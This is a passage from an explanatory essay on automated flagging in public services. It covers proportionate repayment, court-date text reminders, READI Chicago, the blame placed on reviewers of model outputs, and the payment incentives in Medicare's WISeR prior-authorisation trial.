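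**Repayment should be proportionate.** Suppose a Dutch parent received €10,000 and was entitled to €9,700. A proportionate demand would be €300, payable in instalments if necessary. Demanding the full €10,000 makes a small mistake ruinous and makes any error by the tax office 33 times as expensive for the parent. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the official who led the review in Michigan suggested that legislators reduce the state's penalties for unemployment fraud, which she called the highest in the country.

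The last safeguard is to separate mistakes from fraud. The Dutch ombudsman told the parliamentary inquiry that the government used the word "fraud" for any misstep, even by people who hadn't understood the rules (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). France, by contrast, adopted a law in August 2018 that gives people a "right to make a mistake". Someone who breaks a rule for the first time, or gives incorrect information by accident, can correct it without a penalty, either unprompted or within a period that the administration sets. The protection doesn't apply to fraud or deliberate breaches, but the administration has to prove these. It also excludes some rules, including those that protect public health and safety.

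The French law removes the penalty but not the debt. It would have helped the many people in Michigan who had been overpaid by accident, because they would have returned only the extra money. It would not have helped the woman in the averaging example, who made no mistake and owed nothing. A dishonest person could also pass off a first fraud as an accident, but would still have to return the money and couldn't use the same excuse again.

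### Speed, deterrence and the cost of waiting

Agencies have good reasons to want fast, automated checks. Before MiDAS, Michigan's auditor estimated that mistakes and undetected fraud had cost the state $260 million (Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011)). A contractor recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to make fraud findings, which they saw as "too punitive on the claimant". Fast checks can also help honest claimants. Someone who misunderstands how to report her wages will owe much less if the agency tells her after two weeks instead of two years.

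Financial incentives can distort these aims. The Dutch inquiry found that counting recovered benefits as income encouraged officials to look for fraud where none existed. In Michigan, the fund that received penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service.

The argument from deterrence is that people will cheat less if they expect punishment. But honest people must expect to avoid it. If a cheat and an honest person face different chances of a penalty, cheating pays only when

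**gain from cheating > (cheat's chance of a penalty − honest person's chance) × penalty.**

In the worked example, the model flags 80% of incorrect claims and 10% of correct ones. If every flag led to a £1,000 penalty, the threat would deter anyone who expected to gain less than £700 from an incorrect claim. If the model flagged 50% of correct claims, the same penalty would deter only those who expected to gain less than £300. Under Robodebt's averaging, the honest woman and the cheat faced the same debt, so the threat of it gave neither a reason to be honest. Penalties also can't deter mistakes people don't know they are making, although they may make people more careful with forms.

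The cost of waiting for a check depends on whether the money has already been paid out. Most of the money demanded under Robodebt and MiDAS was for past benefits, so speed was a very weak reason to skip the check. At 5% annual interest, waiting another month to collect the average Robodebt claim would have cost the government about A$17, even if the debt had been real. Some debtors might have become harder to trace, but after several years one more month would rarely have mattered.

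Waiting costs more when the flag concerns current payments. Suppose each claim in the worked example is worth £500 a month, a dispute takes one month, and the agency later recovers half of anything it wrongly pays. Continuing all 1,140 payments would lose £40,000 on the 160 incorrect claims. Stopping them all would do £392,000 of harm to the other 980 claimants, using the earlier figure of £400 each. Under the threshold formula, stopping first costs less once more than about 62% of flags are correct. An agency with very accurate flags therefore has a serious argument for stopping payments early, though the people it wrongly flags still need a quick hearing.

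Delaying payment is easiest to justify when criminals file claims under stolen or invented names, because the agency may never find them again. During the pandemic Michigan made at least $3.9 billion in improper unemployment payments and probably won't recover most of it, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion in improper unemployment payments, audit says*. Checking identities before the first payment could have prevented some of this loss, but honest claimants would have had to wait too. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 fraud investigations open and had paid nothing in nearly 80% of them (Michigan Capitol Confidential). Starting payments automatically after a deadline would limit the wait for honest claimants, but some fake claims would get through whenever the agency fell behind.

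## When a flag triggers help

Michigan's benefits agency treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, and American courts often respond to a missed hearing in much the same way. The judge issues a warrant, and the defendant may go to jail the next time they encounter the police. To prevent missed hearings, judges also demand bail from some defendants or jail them until trial. Reminding people of the date is a much milder response to the same risk, and researchers have tested it on tens of thousands of defendants.

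### Court-date reminders

New York City police issue summonses for minor offences such as disorderly conduct or trespassing in a park. Recipients must appear in court 60 to 90 days later, and historically about 40% have not. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (2020) describes two experiments by Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah on whether many who missed court had forgotten the date or never noticed it.

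The old summons form gave the court date near the bottom and mentioned the arrest warrant only on the back. The city moved the date to the top and printed the warning in bold on the front. Officers switched forms at different times, often when their old pads ran out, so the researchers could compare the last people to get an old form from each officer with the first to get a new one. The new form reduced missed hearings from 47% to about 41%.

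The second experiment covered 23,243 people who had given the police a mobile number. The researchers randomly chose who would receive text messages seven days, three days and one day before the hearing, and what information the messages would include besides the time and place.

| Messages | Missed the hearing |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| Suggested making a plan to attend | 31.9% |
| Warned of a warrant | 29.0% |
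| Mixed both kinds | 28.0% |

Messages that mentioned the warrant worked best, so some people probably hadn't known that missing a hearing could lead to one. The threat may not have had much effect on people who did know. In 2017 the city stopped using warrants to enforce attendance for many low-level offences, and the share of people who missed those hearings did not rise significantly.

Fishbane and her colleagues couldn't tell how many people the reminders had kept out of jail. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Santa Clara County, California, with 5,709 clients of the public defender, the office that represents people who can't afford a lawyer. Some faced felony charges, which are much more serious than a New York summons. Half of all the clients, chosen at random, received text reminders.

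Judges issued warrants at the next court date for 12.1% of clients who got no reminders and 9.7% of those who did. By the end of the experiment, 6.6% of clients without reminders and 5.2% of those with them had gone to jail because of a missed hearing, so the office has to remind about 71 clients to keep one out of jail. The messages cost about 60 cents per client per case, or $43 for each jailing avoided. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in jailing rates runs from 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points, so that cost could be from $23 to $300. Even $300 is small compared with what a person can lose by going to jail.

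In an earlier trial with 30,870 defendants, text reminders reduced missed hearings by 39% but had no detectable effect on jail bookings. In another, with only 946 defendants, warrants rose slightly among people who got reminders, though this could easily have been chance. The evidence that reminders improve attendance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they keep people out of jail.

Text reminders can't help people the court has no way to reach. Only about 11% of New York defendants had given the police a phone number, and in Santa Clara 57 people replied that the message had gone to the wrong person. Reminders also don't provide childcare or a lift to the courthouse.

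### Reminders without a prediction

Reminders are so cheap that a court doesn't need a model to decide who should get them. Suppose a missed hearing does $500 of harm (an invented figure) and reminders prevent a fifth of missed hearings. A 60-cent reminder is then worth sending to anyone with more than a 0.6% chance of missing court, which includes nearly every defendant. New York now texts everyone who gives a phone number, so there are no wrong flags to correct.

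Fishbane and her colleagues think that beliefs about defendants help explain why courts didn't adopt reminders much earlier. The researchers asked members of the public how to make sure that people kept various appointments. For court dates, 43% preferred reminders or clearer paperwork to a stiffer penalty, compared with 65% for other duties such as paying a bill or seeing a doctor. People tended to assume that defendants skip court on purpose. In another experiment, support for reminders and clearer forms rose from 63% to 82% when participants first had to write down one way that someone might miss court by accident. Among 145 criminal-justice professionals, most of them prosecutors, support was 89%.

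Prediction could still be useful for choosing who gets more expensive help, such as a ride to court. Clients' replies to the reminders may provide that prediction. In Santa Clara, the messages asked clients to confirm that they would attend. Of those who did, 2.9% received a warrant at their first court date, compared with 16.8% of those who didn't. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues can't say whether confirming made people more likely to attend or whether reliable people were more likely to confirm. Either way, an office with time for only a few phone calls could start with the clients who hadn't replied.

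Reminders can also make the risk scores that judges use less accurate. Many of the tools that produce these scores were trained on records of defendants who never received a reminder, so they may overestimate the risk for people who do. A judge could jail someone for a risk that a text message had already reduced. An agency that introduces effective help therefore needs to check whether its old scores are still accurate.

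### Jobs and therapy in Chicago

Some help costs too much to give to everyone. The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago, offered men at high risk of gun violence a subsidised job for up to 18 months and cognitive behavioural therapy. In group sessions three mornings a week, the men practised noticing the thoughts that can turn an argument into a shooting and choosing a different response. They earned at least $11 an hour for work such as cleaning parks, and received a $25 gift card for each session. Results for America's *READI Chicago* puts the cost at $23,000 per participant a year.

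*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men from five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. There weren't enough places for everyone, so a lottery decided who received an offer, and the men who didn't receive one formed the comparison group.

The selection found men in extreme danger. Over 20 months, there were 11 shootings or killings for every 100 men without an offer, 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. Yet most of the flags would not have counted as correct, because only about 16% of the comparison group appeared in police records within 18 months as victims of a violent gun crime or as suspects arrested for one. The true share is probably higher, since police make an arrest in few shootings. Still, about 84% of the flags seem to have been wrong, close to the 86% in the worked example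 about benefit claims. Jailing everyone on such a list would do enormous harm, whereas the men READI selected by mistake were offered a paid job, which they could turn down.

About 55% of the men with an offer started the programme. The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, gave equal weight to being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. Participants did slightly better on this measure, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 26% of the time if READI had no effect, so the main result is inconclusive.

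On the three parts of the measure, participants had 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, were shot or killed 12% less often, and had 11% more arrests for other serious violence. Only the first difference came close to ruling out chance, and it no longer did once the researchers adjusted for testing three outcomes (p = 0.13). They had also planned to count all the arrests together, and separated the shootings after seeing how high the men's risk was. That change was sensible for a programme meant to prevent shootings, but it is another reason for caution about the 65%.

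The result looks better when each crime is weighted by its estimated cost to society. On that measure, also planned in advance, READI saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, at least four times what it cost (p = 0.03). Shootings and homicides dominate this calculation because they cost much more than other crimes. A city official could reasonably find it more useful than a measure that treats a killing and a robbery as equally important. But it depends heavily on a small number of very costly events, so a few more shootings among the participants could have changed it a lot.

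The results cover roughly the length of the programme, so they can't show whether any benefit lasted. UChicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023) describes plans for a follow-up after 40 months. The pandemic also stopped the in-person work for several months and ended recruitment early, which left the trial about 20% smaller than planned.

It isn't clear which part of READI matters most. In *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?*, Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which jobs alone did not reduce violence, and suggest that the therapy may be essential. They interviewed 99 current and former participants. Outreach workers who had kept in touch with former participants helped recruit them, so the interviews may under-represent men who left early or got little from the programme.

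### The algorithm and the outreach workers

READI found most of its candidates through an algorithm that searched police records for the men most likely to be involved in gun violence, and through outreach workers who recommended men they knew in the neighbourhoods. A smaller group came from jails and prisons.

The algorithm predicted that 14% of the men it chose would be involved in violent gun crime within 18 months, compared with 9% of the men whom outreach workers chose. In the comparison group, however, the two sets of men had similar rates of gun violence. The outreach workers apparently knew things that the police records didn't show, such as who was in a current dispute.

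Outreach workers were also much better at getting men to join. Among men offered a place, 78% of those referred by outreach workers started the programme, compared with 37% of those chosen by the algorithm. An accurate prediction may be of little use if nobody can reach the person, and staff couldn't find many of the men on the algorithm's list. Others distrusted the staff, already had a job or had moved away.

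The programme's effects differed too. Among participants referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, or 3.3 per 100 men. The number shot or killed fell by 43%, or 5.6 per 100. After adjustment for multiple tests, the evidence was fairly strong for the fall in arrests (p = 0.03) and weaker for the fall in victims (p = 0.08).

Bhatt and colleagues found that, among the men outreach workers picked, violence fell only for those who also had the algorithm's highest risk scores. This was an exploratory finding, so another trial would have to confirm it. If it holds, a city could ask outreach workers for names and use the algorithm to decide which of them to approach first.

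The outreach workers seem to have considered who would benefit as well as who was in danger. Ana and Ben differed in the same way in the housing example. Staff often said they filtered out men who weren't "ready" to change or who faced too many obstacles. This may have made the programme more effective, but it left out some men who were also likely to be shot. This trial can't show whether a different kind of help would have worked for them.

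The number of places also limits what such a programme can do for a city. Without READI, the 2,456 men in the study would have accounted for about 6% of Chicago's shooting and homicide victims. Halving the risk for every one of them would have reduced the city's victims by only about 3%, though that would still be a large reduction for such a small group.

### Warnings with little help behind them

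A flag can help someone only if the institution has something useful to offer. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are unlikely to finish school, so that teachers can help them in time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2023) examined nearly a decade of the system's records and found that it accurately ranked pupils by their risk of dropping out. It may have raised graduation rates slightly, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had made no difference.

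They also questioned whether the state needed a prediction for each pupil. Dropping out was so concentrated in certain schools and districts that Wisconsin could have directed help just as efficiently according to which school pupils attended. It could have offered extra teaching to everyone in those schools without giving any child a label that might lower a teacher's expectations. This works less well where pupils at risk are spread across many schools, since most of the extra teaching would go to children who didn't need it.

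Georgia State University had more success with an advising programme that used student data. According to Liu and colleagues, the programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. One plausible reason for the difference is that students in Georgia received advice, whereas a Wisconsin school could receive a list of names and have no one free to act on it. The comparison is loose, because university students and schoolchildren leave for different reasons and the Wisconsin study had no randomised control group.

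The information also helps only if staff use it. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which a tool used estimated effects to suggest the most suitable employment programme for each jobseeker, but caseworkers largely ignored the suggestions. In such a case, an evaluation that found no benefit would provide little evidence about whether the suggestions were good.

Staff at Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention programme phone the people its model flags and offer them money and several months of help from a caseworker. The county has reported that most participants keep their homes.

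Some of those people, like Ben, might have kept their homes anyway. Suppose 85 of every 100 participants stay housed. The programme prevents 20 cases of homelessness if 65 of 100 similar people stay housed without help, but none if 85 do. The California Policy Lab, the university research group that built the model, set up a randomised trial to measure this difference.

### When the police hold the list

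Several years before READI, Chicago's police department had its own list of people at risk of gun violence, the Strategic Subject List. Like READI's algorithm, it relied on police records. The police planned to visit some people on the list, warn them about the consequences of further crime and offer them social services.

The RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated an early version of the list from 2013 and published its findings in 2016. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Few seem to have received any help. Officers had little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suspected that some used the list to look for suspects after a shooting.

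Some of those arrests may have been justified, and solving shootings benefits the public. But a list of people in danger is poor evidence about who fired a gun. It includes likely victims as well as likely offenders, and a man who had been shot before could become a suspect partly because of his injury. The people on the list were not randomly chosen, so an unmeasured difference may explain part of the rise in arrests.

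Reuse of this kind can also make help less effective, because people avoid services that might expose them to the police. Organisations that serve men at risk of gun violence tend to protect their clients' identities, which made it harder for READI's researchers to learn what other help the comparison group had received. In New York, people from neighbourhoods with more Black or Hispanic residents were less likely to have given the police a phone number for reminders. Fishbane and her colleagues don't know whether those residents trusted the police less or whether officers asked them less often. In Santa Clara, the office that defends the clients sent the reminders and held the record of who hadn't confirmed, which a prosecutor might have wanted to show a judge when arguing for bail.

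### Hello Baby

In 2020, Allegheny County, whose child-abuse hotline uses the screening tool described earlier, launched Hello Baby, a support programme for parents of newborns. Any new parent can use its basic services. The county also uses a model to search its records for the families with the greatest needs, and staff offer them more intensive help, including home visits.

Parents can refuse the help and opt out of the scoring. But the county scores a family unless the parents object, and critics doubt that exhausted people with a new baby will see or understand the opt-out notice. Agreeing to a visit is therefore a clearer choice than not opting out of the scoring. The county could ask permission before calculating a score, but the most isolated families, who may need the help most, might be the least likely to reply.

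Critics also object that the department offering this support runs child-protection investigations. A mother might accept a visit for fear that refusing would count against her, or refuse one for fear that the visitor will report her. The county has said that it won't use the Hello Baby score in investigations or penalize families for declining. These protections are important, but parents have to trust the county to keep them.

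The county could make its promise easier to trust by having a separate organisation hold the scores, block investigators' access to them, log who looks them up and delete them when the offer ends. An outside auditor could then check whether any score had reached an investigator. A law would be stronger than a policy, since a future director could change a policy if a child's death put the department under pressure.

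Even a strict rule can't completely separate help from enforcement. Staff who visit families must report suspected abuse, and few people would want them to ignore an injured baby. A family that the model selected by mistake may therefore be watched more closely than its neighbours, and a visitor may misread poverty or an untidy home as neglect. Accepting help could lead to an investigation even if the county keeps a promise never to start one because of the score.

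## Who bears the blame for an error

If a Hello Baby visitor misses abuse and a child comes to harm, people will ask why she didn't report it and may overlook how many families the county gave her to visit.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the nearest operator.

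Her first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and let the cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generators, and the substitute reading was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but still wrote in its report that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor without "human failures".

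The law can make a person responsible for an automated system's errors before any occur. According to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), American regulations hold pilots legally responsible for a plane even while software is flying it.

Elish doesn't claim that operators are blameless. In another of her cases, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the car and take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Federal investigators criticised both her inattention and the company's poor supervision of its drivers. She failed at her job, but people are bad at watching a machine for hours when they rarely have to intervene, and Uber had given her that task.

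### One minute per case

One way to divide the blame is to ask how many errors a competent person could have prevented in the same conditions. Suppose the agency in the worked example gives a reviewer one minute for each of its 1,140 flags and puts her name on every decision. In a minute she can glance at a payroll record, which lets her clear 20% of the 980 wrong flags. The other 784 people wrongly flagged lose their payments.

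With 20 minutes per case, reviewers in the earlier example wrongly stopped only 5% of correct claims, or 49. So about 735 of the 784 mistakes come from the time limit, which the reviewer didn't set. If she had skipped the payroll check as well, another 196 people would have lost money, and it would be fair to hold her responsible for those.

The calculation assumes that she had no way to object. If the agency had asked staff whether a minute was enough and she had said yes to please her manager, she would bear a little more of the blame. But junior staff often can't refuse a target. Elish makes a similar point about Three Mile Island, where the management climate may have kept worried operators from speaking up.

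### Follow or override

A reviewer who suspects a flag is wrong has two choices, and each can turn out well or badly. The table shows what typically happens to the reviewer.

| | The flag was right | The flag was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | Nothing | Little, since the model made the same mistake |
| Overrides the model | Blame for ignoring a warning | Seldom any credit, since nothing bad happened |

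Let *q* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the flag is wrong, *a* the penalty for following a wrong flag, and *b* the penalty for overriding a right one. Following has an expected penalty of *q* × *a*, and overriding has one of (1 − *q*) × *b*. A reviewer who cares only about penalties will override when

***q* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).**

If the agency punishes only wrong overrides, *a* is zero and the threshold is 100%. The reviewer will follow the model even when she is 99% sure that it is wrong, because she won't be punished for following it and has a 1% chance of being punished for overriding it. She has noticed the error, so more training in spotting errors won't change what she does, even though her behavior looks like automation bias from outside.

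With the earlier figures of £400 for a wrong stop and £600 for an incorrect claim paid, a reviewer should override a flag whenever *q*, the probability that it is wrong, is above 60%. In the worked example 86% of flags are wrong, so a reviewer who knew nothing else about a case should pay the claim. But if wrong overrides are ten times as bad for her as wrong agreements, her threshold rises to 91% and she stops the payment. Across all 1,140 flags, stopping every payment does £392,000 of harm, while paying every claim loses £96,000.

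Making the two penalties proportional to the harm wouldn't be enough, because the agency can only punish mistakes it discovers. If it learns of only one in ten wrong stops, through appeals, but finds every incorrect payment in an audit, the reviewer's threshold is about 94%.

Penalties aren't reviewers' only motive. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline a high-scoring call, and they still declined many. People with professional training and a child's safety in mind will sometimes accept a personal risk, but an agency shouldn't design a review process that works only if its staff take that risk.

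### Jurors and reviewers

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

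In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too.

Some of this is reasonable, since a doctor who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence. But jurors see only the case that went wrong. A radiologist who dismisses 100 alarms, 99 of them false, may be reading the images very well and still lose in court over the one that was correct. The participants also judged short written cases on their own, whereas a real jury hears experts and deliberates before it decides.

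There is less evidence on how AI support changes reviewers' own sense of responsibility. Faas and colleagues found that the university tutors felt mostly free to do the work as they liked, though they doubted that their corrections changed anything. Freedom to decide evidently doesn't guarantee that people feel their decisions count. The study didn't measure responsibility directly, but it cites earlier research in which overseers felt useless beside a very accurate system. It also draws on a distinction between a person who can correct a process from outside and one who must approve every output. If the second person approves outputs out of routine, the agency has someone to hold responsible but no oversight.

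### Just culture

Punishing mistakes also gives people a reason to hide them. Aviation and medicine have tried to address this with "just culture", in which an organisation learns from honest mistakes and punishes only recklessness. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional rule violation to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. EU aviation law similarly protects staff who acted in line with their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence or deliberate violations.

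Hospitals often sort the conduct behind an error into three categories. Someone who makes a slip gets support, someone who has drifted into a risky shortcut gets coaching, and someone who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk faces discipline. The category doesn't depend on the severity of the outcome, so a nurse who misreads a label has made the same slip whether or not the patient is harmed.

For each decision, a benefits agency could record the model's output, the facts on the screen, the time available and the reviewer's reason. When an override turns out wrong, a manager could give the file, with the outcome removed, to five colleagues and allow them the same time to decide. If most of them make the same choice, the fault probably lies in the process, and disciplining the reviewer would not fix it. If all five spot a document that the reviewer never opened, she may need coaching. A reviewer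 who had plenty of time but approved files without reading them so she could leave early would have a much weaker defence.

The same protection should cover people who report errors in the model, such as the odd scores that Allegheny's faulty software produced. A screener may keep quiet about an odd score if reporting it means defending her own decision. The agency also has to record and check decisions that agree with the model, because examining only the overrides will make overriding look riskier than agreeing.

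### Could it shelter the institution?

Just culture might protect front-line staff from the blame that Green fears will fall on them, without returning that blame to those higher up. A claimant who has lost her home may hear "we don't blame individuals" as "nobody is to blame". An agency could call every failure a learning opportunity, keep the reports confidential and continue as before.

Discipline and compensation are separate questions. In many legal systems, an employer has to pay for its employees' negligence at work even if it chooses not to punish them. A legislature could go further and make the agency compensate every claimant whose benefits were wrongly stopped, without proof that anyone was careless. This would increase the agency's liability while reducing the blame placed on individual staff.

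That would also give the agency a financial reason to allow reviewers more than one minute. At £400 each, the 784 wrong stops would cost it £313,600 in compensation. Giving reviewers 20 minutes would add about £10,800 in staff time and let through 32 incorrect claims worth £19,200, but it would avoid £294,000 of that compensation.

I doubt money alone would be enough for a public body, because taxpayers fund the compensation. Robodebt cost the Australian government more than A$2.4 billion, long after officials had ignored their own lawyers' warnings. Institutions could address this by applying just culture to managers too, since it still punishes people who knowingly take unjustifiable risks. A manager who keeps a one-minute limit after tests show that it fails has done so.

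### Paying for denials in WISeR

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. Six private companies use AI and clinicians to check whether certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, meet Medicare's existing rules. Doctors can ask for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays.

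CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every denial of advance approval, but not every approval. The clinicians therefore review the decisions where a mistake can hurt a patient most, but their employer earns money when they confirm a denial.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation for a denied request:

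**fee = typical cost of the treatment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier**

The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying in 2025. If the discount were 10%, a company with a good quality score would receive $2,250 for denying a $10,000 treatment and nothing for approving it.

The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, so a company with the lowest score still keeps $2,025 of that $2,250 fee. A company with the top score would earn $225,000 for denying 100 such requests, and one with the lowest score would earn more than that by denying 112.

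CMS takes back the fee if a doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days or wins an appeal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this discourages wrongful denials, as does requiring companies to review unlimited resubmissions at their own expense. But if patients and doctors get only 30% of wrong denials overturned, the company still earns an average of $1,575 per wrong denial, less the cost of the extra reviews. To cancel that gain, CMS would have to fine the company $5,250 for each overturned denial, on top of taking back the fee.

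The number of overturned denials may be low for reasons other than the denials being correct. After a denial, a doctor can resubmit the request and ask to speak to a clinician at the company. A formal appeal is possible only if the doctor provides the treatment anyway and submits a claim, and Medicare refuses it. If the patient gives up before then, the denial is never appealed and the company keeps its fee.

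The other safeguard is auditing. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that CMS may remove companies with a high rate of inaccurate decisions. For a company that hopes to stay until 2031, the threat of removal could matter far more than losing 10% of its fees, but only if the audits are frequent and strict. CMS has acted on delays by ordering Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, to submit a plan for correcting its slow reviews, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the trial. Wrong denials are harder to find than delays because an auditor has to reread the medical file rather than check a log.

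Early results don't show how many denials were wrong. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that researchers found use of the targeted treatments fell by about 20% compared with other states, but couldn't tell how much of the lost care was wasteful. In Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Some of the other requests may only have lacked a document. The same newsletter's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* says that CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

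Abolishing the reviews would leave doctors and manufacturers with the opposite incentive, because they earn more when Medicare pays for more treatment. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the treatments in the trial, rose nearly 700% in two years and led the government's inspector general to warn of fraud.

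According to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), CMS pays Medicare's ordinary contractors for pre-payment reviews based on what the work costs, so a denial earns them no more than an approval. CMS could pay the WISeR companies the same way, have independent clinicians recheck a random sample of approvals and denials, and charge the companies for mistakes of either kind. A company would then lose no money when its clinician correctly overruled a denial proposed by the software.
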